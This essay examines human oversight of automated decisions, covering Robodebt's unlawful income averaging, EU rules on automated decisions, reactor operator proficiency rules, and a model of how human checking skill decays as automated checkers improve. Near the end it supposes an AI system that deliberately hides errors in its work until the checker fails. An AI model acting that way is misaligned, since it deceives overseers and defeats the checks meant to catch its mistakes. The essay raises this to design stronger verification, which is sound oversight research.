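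Before Robodebt, a discrepancy was only a reason to review someone's file. The commission's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person, and if that didn't explain the discrepancy, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

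This was slow, and it left most discrepancies uninvestigated. But detailed pay records gave the officer an independent check because, unlike an annual total, they show when someone earned the money.

These reviews were not always lawful either, since an officer can apply a wrong rule just as a computer can. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a related practice called income apportionment, which spread earnings over two or more benefit fortnights when the law didn't allow it.

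### What the scheme automated

The department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to review them at the old rate. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Under Robodebt, the tax office's annual figure became the main evidence. The system sent the person a letter asking them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they accepted the figure, didn't reply or gave an explanation the department rejected, the software averaged their income, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

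According to Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, a Centrelink employee was supposed to endorse the result of the data match and any new information from the recipient, but in the vast majority of cases income averaging determined the outcome. Compliance officers also dealt with people who got in touch, and had instructions to direct them back to the website. The department had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. The scheme still relied on people, but it moved many of them from investigating debts to helping the public with the system that produced those debts.

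Recipients became responsible for finding evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business, and some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Only about 40% of people contacted the department in the 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases.

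### How averaging created false debts

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. The Australian financial year starts in July and has 26 fortnights, so the system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for each fortnight.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
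| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, that she can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. With no income, she is entitled to the full A$500. With an income of A$1,000, she would be entitled to much less:

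500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The system therefore calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

The annual income and the division in this example are both correct, so an official who repeated the calculation would get the same answer and approve the debt. To find the mistake, they would have to ask whether she had earned the same amount all year and check pay records that the department no longer collected.

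If her employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the software could have spread her income over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Exact dates also wouldn't have helped someone with irregular shifts. According to another Austaxpolicy article, more than 80% of benefit recipients whose income varied had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

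People who cooperated could also end up with a debt. The woman in the example might log on and confirm that her employer's name and the figure of A$26,000 were right. She would see no warning that the system would then average the figure. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Staff who saw the error

Officials identified the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, and in November 2014 one of its acting directors, David Mason, wrote that the proposal was flawed because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) collects this and similar warnings. The department's lawyers also doubted that averaging was lawful. A briefing to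 ministers in February 2015 said that legislation would have to change. By March, the version prepared for Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that officers had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, because she feared that Campbell was being misled about how much the process had changed. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 and that her warnings went unheeded.

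Other staff made similar claims anonymously. In a submission quoted by Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, a former Centrelink employee said colleagues at their service centre had noticed "from day one" that averaging was unfair and illegal. Such submissions reached the commission after everyone knew the scheme was unlawful, so hindsight may have influenced them. The emails are better evidence because they date from the time. They don't show how many officers understood the error, though, and the commission found that many struggled to use the system at all.

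Taylor had the skill to recognise a false debt, was paying attention, and did not defer to the computer. She still could not exercise meaningful judgement, because nobody gave her the power to change the result. More training or a better screen would not have helped, but her managers could have helped by acting on what she told them. Two of the commission's 57 recommendations call for genuine consultation with frontline staff and better ways for them to give feedback.

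An official who understood the error did not necessarily oppose it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the social services department, emailed her concerns about the "smoothing process" in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that in 2017 she intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and was then examining the scheme.

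### Reviewers who could change only one case

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available, and that its rules reflected the law. He had to rely partly on what the two departments told him, and they had given him a misleading account of their own legal advice. Ministers cited his report to answer critics.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal did better at reviewing the debts that people challenged. Its members could make meaningful judgements because they had an independent view and the power to overturn a debt. Several ruled that an average alone could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected each of those cases and did not appeal, but it continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

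The government changed the scheme only when two recipients took it to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone.

The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2021, the Federal Court also approved A$112 million in compensation, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the case, appealed that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission had shown how officials concealed the scheme's legal problems. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million, according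 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028.

About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme registered for the new settlement. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for. Some people went without food. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

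### The European rule on solely automated decisions

The royal commission proposed a clear route to a review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain explanations of how the system works, publication of its rules so that outside experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend the obvious remedy of requiring a person to review such decisions. European law relies more on the individual reviewer.

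Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

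The rule applies only to "solely" automated decisions, so organisations could easily avoid it if one click by an employee counted as human involvement. Europe's data protection authorities therefore say in their guidance that organisations can't fabricate human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a company that rates how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting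 this argument would leave her without effective protection, because SCHUFA would fall outside the rule and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

After SCHUFA, a company can't escape Article 22 just because a person later acts on its automated output. The court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, which is a better test than whether a human was present. But it did not say how much independent judgment that person must exercise for a decision to fall outside the rule, and it left the German court to decide whether a national law authorised this kind of scoring.

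If the GDPR had applied in Australia, Robodebt's defenders could have argued that an employee was supposed to endorse each match. That argument would probably have failed under the European guidance, because an employee who routinely endorses the averaged income figure has no real influence on the result.

### What the AI Act requires of systems and overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes into more detail about the overseer. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. Article 14 mainly requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures that suit the risks and the system's degree of autonomy.

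The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles how two pilots cross-check each other.

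Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the systems perform, suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the records it generates automatically for at least six months.

Robodebt's compliance officers most needed the requirement that overseers have authority. An engineer who seals a design must be involved from conception to completion, a broader duty than that of the AI Act's overseer, who may first encounter the system after someone else has bought it. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers find errors. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them a button to reject results, and never learn that they approve nine out of ten bad results.

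The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but the Act covers only AI, and its introductory text excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is that kind of rule, but a simple program can do as much damage as a complicated one if nobody can get its results changed.

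The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how they work in practice. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

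### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these may do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some require that officials be free to override a computer's advice, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

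Green argues that all three approaches rest on an untested belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial human step. Officials who are free to override an algorithm often do so badly, and he cites evidence from US courts that judges departed from risk scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. Policies that ask for meaningful oversight tend to rely on explanations and training, but experiments have not shown that these make people reliably better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes.

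His second criticism is that if people can't correct a faulty algorithm, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safer than it is. The agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had trouble defending, and blame the official overseeing it when it goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The European laws leave out even a less demanding version of this test. Under Green's proposal, Robodebt's planners would have had to publicly explain averaging, which they had already removed from the document for Cabinet. But officials willing to mislead Cabinet colleagues and the Ombudsman might have misled a public review too, so the procedure would only work if outsiders could see the rules and the legal advice.

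The claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is also too broad. It draws largely on experiments and courtrooms in which people saw a prediction about a future event and had little to check it against. A compliance officer with a payslip is in a much stronger position, because the payslip can be used to check the algorithm's result. Green's argument is most convincing where the reviewer has only the case file that the algorithm has already used.

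### Professionals who oversaw biased recommendations

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in that position. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from an ordinary system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair.

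The professionals were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was biased. Their choices were less biased by gender when the advice was fair, but their own prejudices still had some influence.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests some of them didn't think correcting discrimination was their job. The decisions were also simulated, and people may take more care with real applicants.

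A simpler reason why nobody treated the biased system differently may be that discrimination is usually a pattern across many cases. A loan officer may find it reasonable when the system rejects one woman with a moderate income. The rejection becomes suspicious only when the officer sees that the system accepted similar men, and someone reviewing applications one by one may never make that comparison. Similarly, one person who disputes the average in a Robodebt letter might be mistaken, but thousands of such complaints point to a fault in the rule.

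### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but have tried to specify what would make it work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (so they must not be exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise this proposal in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*.

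Taylor met the last three conditions but not the first. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation, but they lacked a view of the overall pattern and, in some cases, the motivation. The remedy depends on which condition is missing, so a clearer explanation of the averaging rule would not have helped Taylor, and more authority would have done little for the loan officers.

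Faas and colleagues studied what overseeing an AI is like for people who used to do the task themselves. In four workshops, they gave specialists in psychology and computer science a model solution and 82 test answers that an AI had marked. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small, and the published findings concern what participants said they needed, not how many errors they caught. But they illustrate how an organisation can make a competent, well-meaning overseer's job impossible by assigning too many cases.

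Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer the most complete answer to Green so far. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that an organisation has to assign, resource and train people to do. They would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature alone wouldn't count as success. They also warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

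Their framework distinguishes three possible meanings of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control after the system fails. Error detection, where the person finds and corrects the system's bad results, is more demanding. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. If a law requires "effective" oversight without specifying which meaning applies, an organisation can plan for the least demanding one.

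They also divide the work between several groups. In hospital radiology, for example, a doctor corrects the AI's report on a particular patient, developers look at results across many patients and retrain the system if it gets worse, and a compliance officer enforces the legal requirements. This division addresses the problem in the hiring and lending experiment because it makes someone responsible for the pattern across cases. It would also have suited Robodebt, where one official could have measured how often the method was wrong by comparing averaged debts with real payslips for a few hundred people.

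Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that organisations that use the framework prevent more harm. The framework came out of a research seminar, and they list the questions it leaves unanswered, including what to do when effective oversight isn't feasible. It also assumes that the organisation wants to find its mistakes, but in Robodebt the people who could see the pattern and had the authority to change it were defending the scheme.

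### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an overseer who is responsible for an automated system but has little control over it can take the blame when it fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

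One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447. Public discussion after the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but 17 years later the French appeal court held the airline and the manufacturer entirely responsible. So the operator doesn't always end up with the blame.

Elish's idea also allows that operators can be at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. It had also cut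 the number of people in each car from two to one, removing a colleague who might have noticed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Under Robodebt, the department made recipients responsible for catching its errors but gave them little of the information they needed to do so. It also charged many of them a penalty on the assumption that they had failed to report their income. The judge who approved the 2026 settlement criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

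The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared four of corrupt conduct and made findings against Wilson and Mark Withnell, a general manager at the human services department. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It referred neither to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

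## How reactor operators keep their skill, and how much skill a checker needs

Operators of US nuclear reactors, like airline pilots, mostly supervise equipment that runs itself, and many will never face a serious failure. The rules meant to keep them in practice are unusually specific. Most date from May 1987, when a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing rule took effect (NRC, 1987).

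### What reactor operators have to do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* requires an operator at a power reactor to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must work at least 40 hours in their future position under the direction of a qualified operator before they return to the controls. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift.

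The minimum of 56 hours a quarter mainly keeps operators familiar with the plant and its routines. On a quiet shift they may do little except watch, so they could meet the minimum without practising controlling the reactor by hand. The 40 supervised hours restore familiarity after an absence, much as coming in early gave Bainbridge's manual operators a feel for the process. Those hours would help less if an operator had forgotten how to handle a failure.

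The yearly operating test covers more of that skill. Operators must show that they understand and can do a broad sample of the job's tasks. They also sit a written exam as part of a training programme that restarts at least every two years. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training before the operator returns to licensed work.

The regulation also lists 27 operations and failures for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise twelve of them every year, including start-ups, shutdowns, coolant leaks and losses of electrical power. They practise the rest every two years, including failures of nuclear instruments and automatic controls. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. Senior operators get credit for directing someone else, so they could complete the whole list without touching a control. The NRC may instead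 approve a programme that a plant has based on its own analysis of the job.

These rehearsals give operators recent practice with every listed failure, but operators may still not recognise an unlisted one. The NASA researchers suspected the same weakness in airline training.

### Evidence that the rules work

The NRC knows much more about its operators' practice than the FAA knew about pilots' hand-flying. Operators who renew a licence must state roughly how many hours they have operated the plant. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors watch operators at each site four times a year in the control room and four more times during training or exams.

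In 1990 the NRC reported that its exams had shown that some plants' training programmes were unsatisfactory. In simulator tests at the Brunswick plant, crews struggled to keep the water in the reactor vessel at the right level because the operators at the panels didn't keep their supervisors informed. At Limerick, operators confused their supervisor by reporting vital information all at once. Checking only how many shifts operators had worked would not have revealed either problem.

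Operators still make basic mistakes under these rules. The NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*, a slide presentation, lists examples from 2019 and 2020. In one, operators trying to adjust the plant's electrical output switched an automatic voltage regulator to manual by mistake. WANO, an international association of nuclear operators, reports that members of its Atlanta centre have had significantly fewer such events in recent years, but it is reporting on its own members.

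None of these records compares operators who follow the rules with similar operators who don't, so we can't tell whether the rules make mistakes less common. The records do show that someone regularly finds out whether operators can do the job. Most organisations don't know this about the people who check their automated systems.

Operators of new reactors may face less rigid requirements. An optional licensing framework took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. One section of the framework, *Training, examination, and proficiency program* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an exam at least every 24 months but lets each plant propose how much practice its operators need. Under the NRC's guidance to its staff, *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), a plant can use the old minimum of shifts and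 supervised hours without further justification. A plant that wants to require less must explain why that would be enough, and the old rule includes no method for working this out.

### How to measure a checker's skill

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose a method that starts from the errors people must catch when the automated checker is unavailable. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

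A reviewer's hit rate is the share of faulty items they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. You need both to judge a reviewer's skill, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Imagine that each item makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but chance also affects the reviewer's impression, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The index is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the chance variation. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of item:

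d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.645. If a reviewer starts flagging more of everything, both rates rise but d′ stays the same. Only getting better at telling faulty items from sound ones increases d′.

Evidence from independent sources adds up if you square d′. Averaging four independent readings halves the chance variation, which doubles d′ and quadruples its square. The square therefore grows in proportion to the amount of evidence:

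d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people could detect without training for this task. In Gan and Gan's middle example, the baseline is 0.25, human skill is 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25.

Without the checker, the total is 2.71, so d′ is about 1.645. Reviewers who allow 5% false alarms set their threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound item. The average faulty item falls at this threshold, so they catch 50% of errors. With the checker, the total is 8.96, so d′ is about 2.993. The average faulty item is now 1.348 standard deviations above the threshold, so people and checker together catch 91% of errors.

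To catch 90% without the checker, the reviewers would need a skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what they have. The organisation's choice of target therefore matters a great deal.

The same arithmetic can reveal automation bias. In this example, the checker alone would catch about 80% of errors with 5% false alarms. If people using it also caught only 80%, they would be adding nothing, perhaps because they deferred to it or spotted only the errors it had already caught. The comparison works best when the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail discards some of its evidence. Testing the checker alone on new cases can also reveal an unnoticed drop in its accuracy.

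Small tests measure skill only roughly. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, Gan and Gan put the standard error of the squared index at about 0.8. A test of that size can distinguish the middle organisation's 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need for 90% detection, but it can't detect the 0.37 the organisation would lose in one period without practice or training.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

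In the model, an organisation then chooses how much practice and training to pay for. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and knows that skill fades, so complacency can't explain its choices. Its people lose 15% of their skill each period unless the organisation replaces it, and the checker is out of action a fifth of the time on average. Gan and Gan compare three different checkers, each in an organisation that has just had a long spell without an interruption.

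| Checker adds to d′² | Human skill kept | Errors caught while checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does worst when the checker fails, because people have little left to catch while it works. If reviewers have a skill of 2.46, one more unit would raise detection from about 72% to 79% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the best. The extra unit would still add 11 percentage points while the checker is down, but the organisation would have to spend resources maintaining it all the time. It therefore stops routine practice and keeps only a little training.

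This is a reasonable choice if the organisation cares only about its average cost. Over a long history, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%, but interruptions are uncommon, so a company that looked only at its overall results would not notice the problem.

These percentages come from a model with made-up values, and nobody has measured a fall from 99.3% to 21.5% in a real organisation. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study and the NASA pilot study but acknowledge that neither isolates the mechanism. To test it, they propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, recording how much the teams practise, and repeatedly testing them without the tool. If unaided detection did not decline even though people practised less, skill might not fade the way the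 model assumes.

### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

The organisations in the table recover fairly quickly because new training starts to help in the next period. In another example, Gan and Gan assume that the training first helps four periods after the checker fails, and that people lose 10% of their skill each period.

Suppose the organisation needs skill of 1, in whatever units its detection target requires. If it starts with exactly 1, it meets the target at first, but then has only 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 before the new training helps. To have enough for all four decisions, it must start with:

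1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The calculation divides by 0.9 three times because skill fades three times between the first decision and the fourth. If training took eight periods, the starting stock would have to be about 2.09, more than twice the skill the target requires.

The organisation needs less in reserve if trainees are already due to qualify, if outside experts can arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice. It could need much more if the only people who can teach the skill have left.

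### When the result fails

A better checking tool weakens the reserve of human skill only if it can replace that skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret. An organisation with such a tool would have reason to train its people more.

The result can also fail if the organisation allows a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%. Reviewers with weak evidence then catch so few errors that each extra piece of evidence can help more than the last, so a slightly better checker may make human skill more valuable. This exception no longer applies once the checker and the baseline evidence together catch at least half of the errors.

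Cheap training might also fully replace the lost practice. If people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, they catch fewer errors together than the formula predicts. The pathologists who often misdiagnosed the same lung samples as their AI had this problem.

The model also assumes that somebody notices when the checker fails, and that errors are no more common after a failure. A software update that both disables the checker and introduces faults would break the second assumption. So would an AI system that deliberately hid errors in its work, because it could wait until the checker had just failed, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors.

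For this reason, Gan and Gan distinguish minimising average cost from setting a minimum detection rate that the organisation must always meet. A minimum still works if errors of the specified kind cluster at the worst moment, and the organisation doesn't have to estimate how often rare interruptions occur. It doesn't protect against kinds of error that nobody specified, or when there are more suspicious items than people have time to inspect.

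### Planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to test people on, so an organisation can plant known errors among items it has already verified. For example, airport X-ray machines routinely insert fake images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, then display a message that the threat was a test. Managers get a count of hits and misses, and screeners get feedback they would rarely get from real bombs.

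In a 2005 laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Planting images of targets could therefore make screeners more alert as well as test them. But some of the improvement might come from screeners becoming more willing to raise the alarm, so managers should count false alarms too.

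Planted errors are also better for keeping people alert to a known danger than for discovering an unknown one, because someone has to think of an error before planting it. Robodebt's managers could have tested their staff with files from people who had worked for half the year, but anyone who thought of that test would already have understood what was wrong with averaging.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

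A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the machine's answer can't have copied that answer, and practises making the whole judgement every time. Once the organisation learns which decisions were right, it can also use the records to measure regularly how well reviewers perform unaided on real cases.

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide first. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so an employer might find it hard to keep staff using them.

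Deciding before seeing the machine's answer does little for reviewers who lack the skill to judge. The least practised reviewers in Gan and Gan's table would still miss more than three quarters of errors when they decided alone. Deciding first also takes nearly as long as doing the work without the machine, so it suits a doctor reading a scan much better than a programmer reviewing a million lines of new code. An organisation could ask reviewers to decide first on a random sample of cases and get much of the measurement in a fraction of the time.

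### Simulators

Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise at work. The evidence is strongest for specific skills. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation combined with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical education. They caution that organisers still have to check for each task whether the exercises cover the range of cases people would meet in ordinary work.

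Simulators also need upkeep, because people can learn the wrong lesson from one that behaves differently from the real system, as airline simulators once did in a full stall. The new reactor rules require plants that use a simulator for training or exams to keep testing it throughout its life, and to promptly correct discrepancies or justify leaving them.

The simulator tests at Brunswick and Limerick also revealed poor teamwork, which a test using documents with planted errors would have missed. There is no obvious substitute for simulators when a skill involves several people acting under time pressure.

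### Pausing the work

An organisation that loses its checker can stop approving things until the checker is back. Stopping requires no human skill at detecting errors, but somebody has to notice that the checker has failed and have the authority to stop approvals. Software can often still compile when the security scanner has failed to analyse it, so a company might keep releasing unchecked code unless it has arranged for releases to stop in that case.

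A partial pause is also possible. If reviewers in the organisation with the best checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails. But they also hold back 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50. This helps only if someone can deal with the held items later or delay does little harm.

The evidence for pausing comes from arithmetic and common sense rather than experiments. Whether pausing is safe depends mainly on the work. A software release can usually wait a day, but Flight 447 had to keep flying, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. A welfare department can stop issuing new debts fairly easily, although Robodebt continued for years after staff first objected.

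### What it costs to keep the skill

The minimum for reactor operators comes to between 224 and 240 hours a year. This probably adds almost no work for operators who already work regular shifts, but it is a real burden for people who have moved to other jobs at the plant and want to keep an active licence.

In most other work, practising is slower than letting the machine do the job, so the organisation gives up some of the savings that led it to automate. Gan and Gan estimate what it would cost to require that people always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. The organisations with the two weaker checkers would pay nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. For the organisation with the best checker, the cost per period would rise by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. The organisation with the middle checker pays 1.203, so in this example at least, a company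 could buy the better checker, keep its people in practice and still pay much less than it would with the middle one.

Companies have less reason to keep their people in practice if someone else suffers from their mistakes. In the model, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker fails, its people catch 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making the organisation liable for all the harm would remove this extra incentive to cut practice, but it wouldn't guarantee the 50% minimum. The organisation with the best checker already bears all the harm and still falls well short of that minimum.

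### When people don't need to keep the skill

An organisation may not need any human reserve if it has another independent check. In the middle example, 50% detection requires a total of 2.71, and the baseline supplies 0.25. A second automated check that contributed the remaining 2.46 would meet the target even if nobody had any trained skill. Most programmers are in roughly this position with compilers.

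The second check has to keep working when the first one fails. Two AI systems that rely on the same faulty reference material may give the same wrong answer. Somebody also has to maintain and test the second check, so even this arrangement may need a few people with the old skill.

The new US licensing framework applies the same idea to reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* covers plants that can meet the safety criteria without anyone having to act in an accident. The safety features must not need manual operation after equipment fails, and no credible human mistake may disable them. To qualify for the lighter rules, a plant owner must show this to the NRC with a formal analysis.

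The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires operators at these plants to practise on the controls or a simulator and take repeat exams. Anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. The requirements are looser than for other operators, since a plant can leave more than 24 months between exams if it justifies doing so, and the NRC doesn't have to approve its proficiency programme in advance. But the NRC expects operators to understand the automatic safety features and know what people can do to back them up, which gives the plant some protection if the analysis turns out to be wrong.
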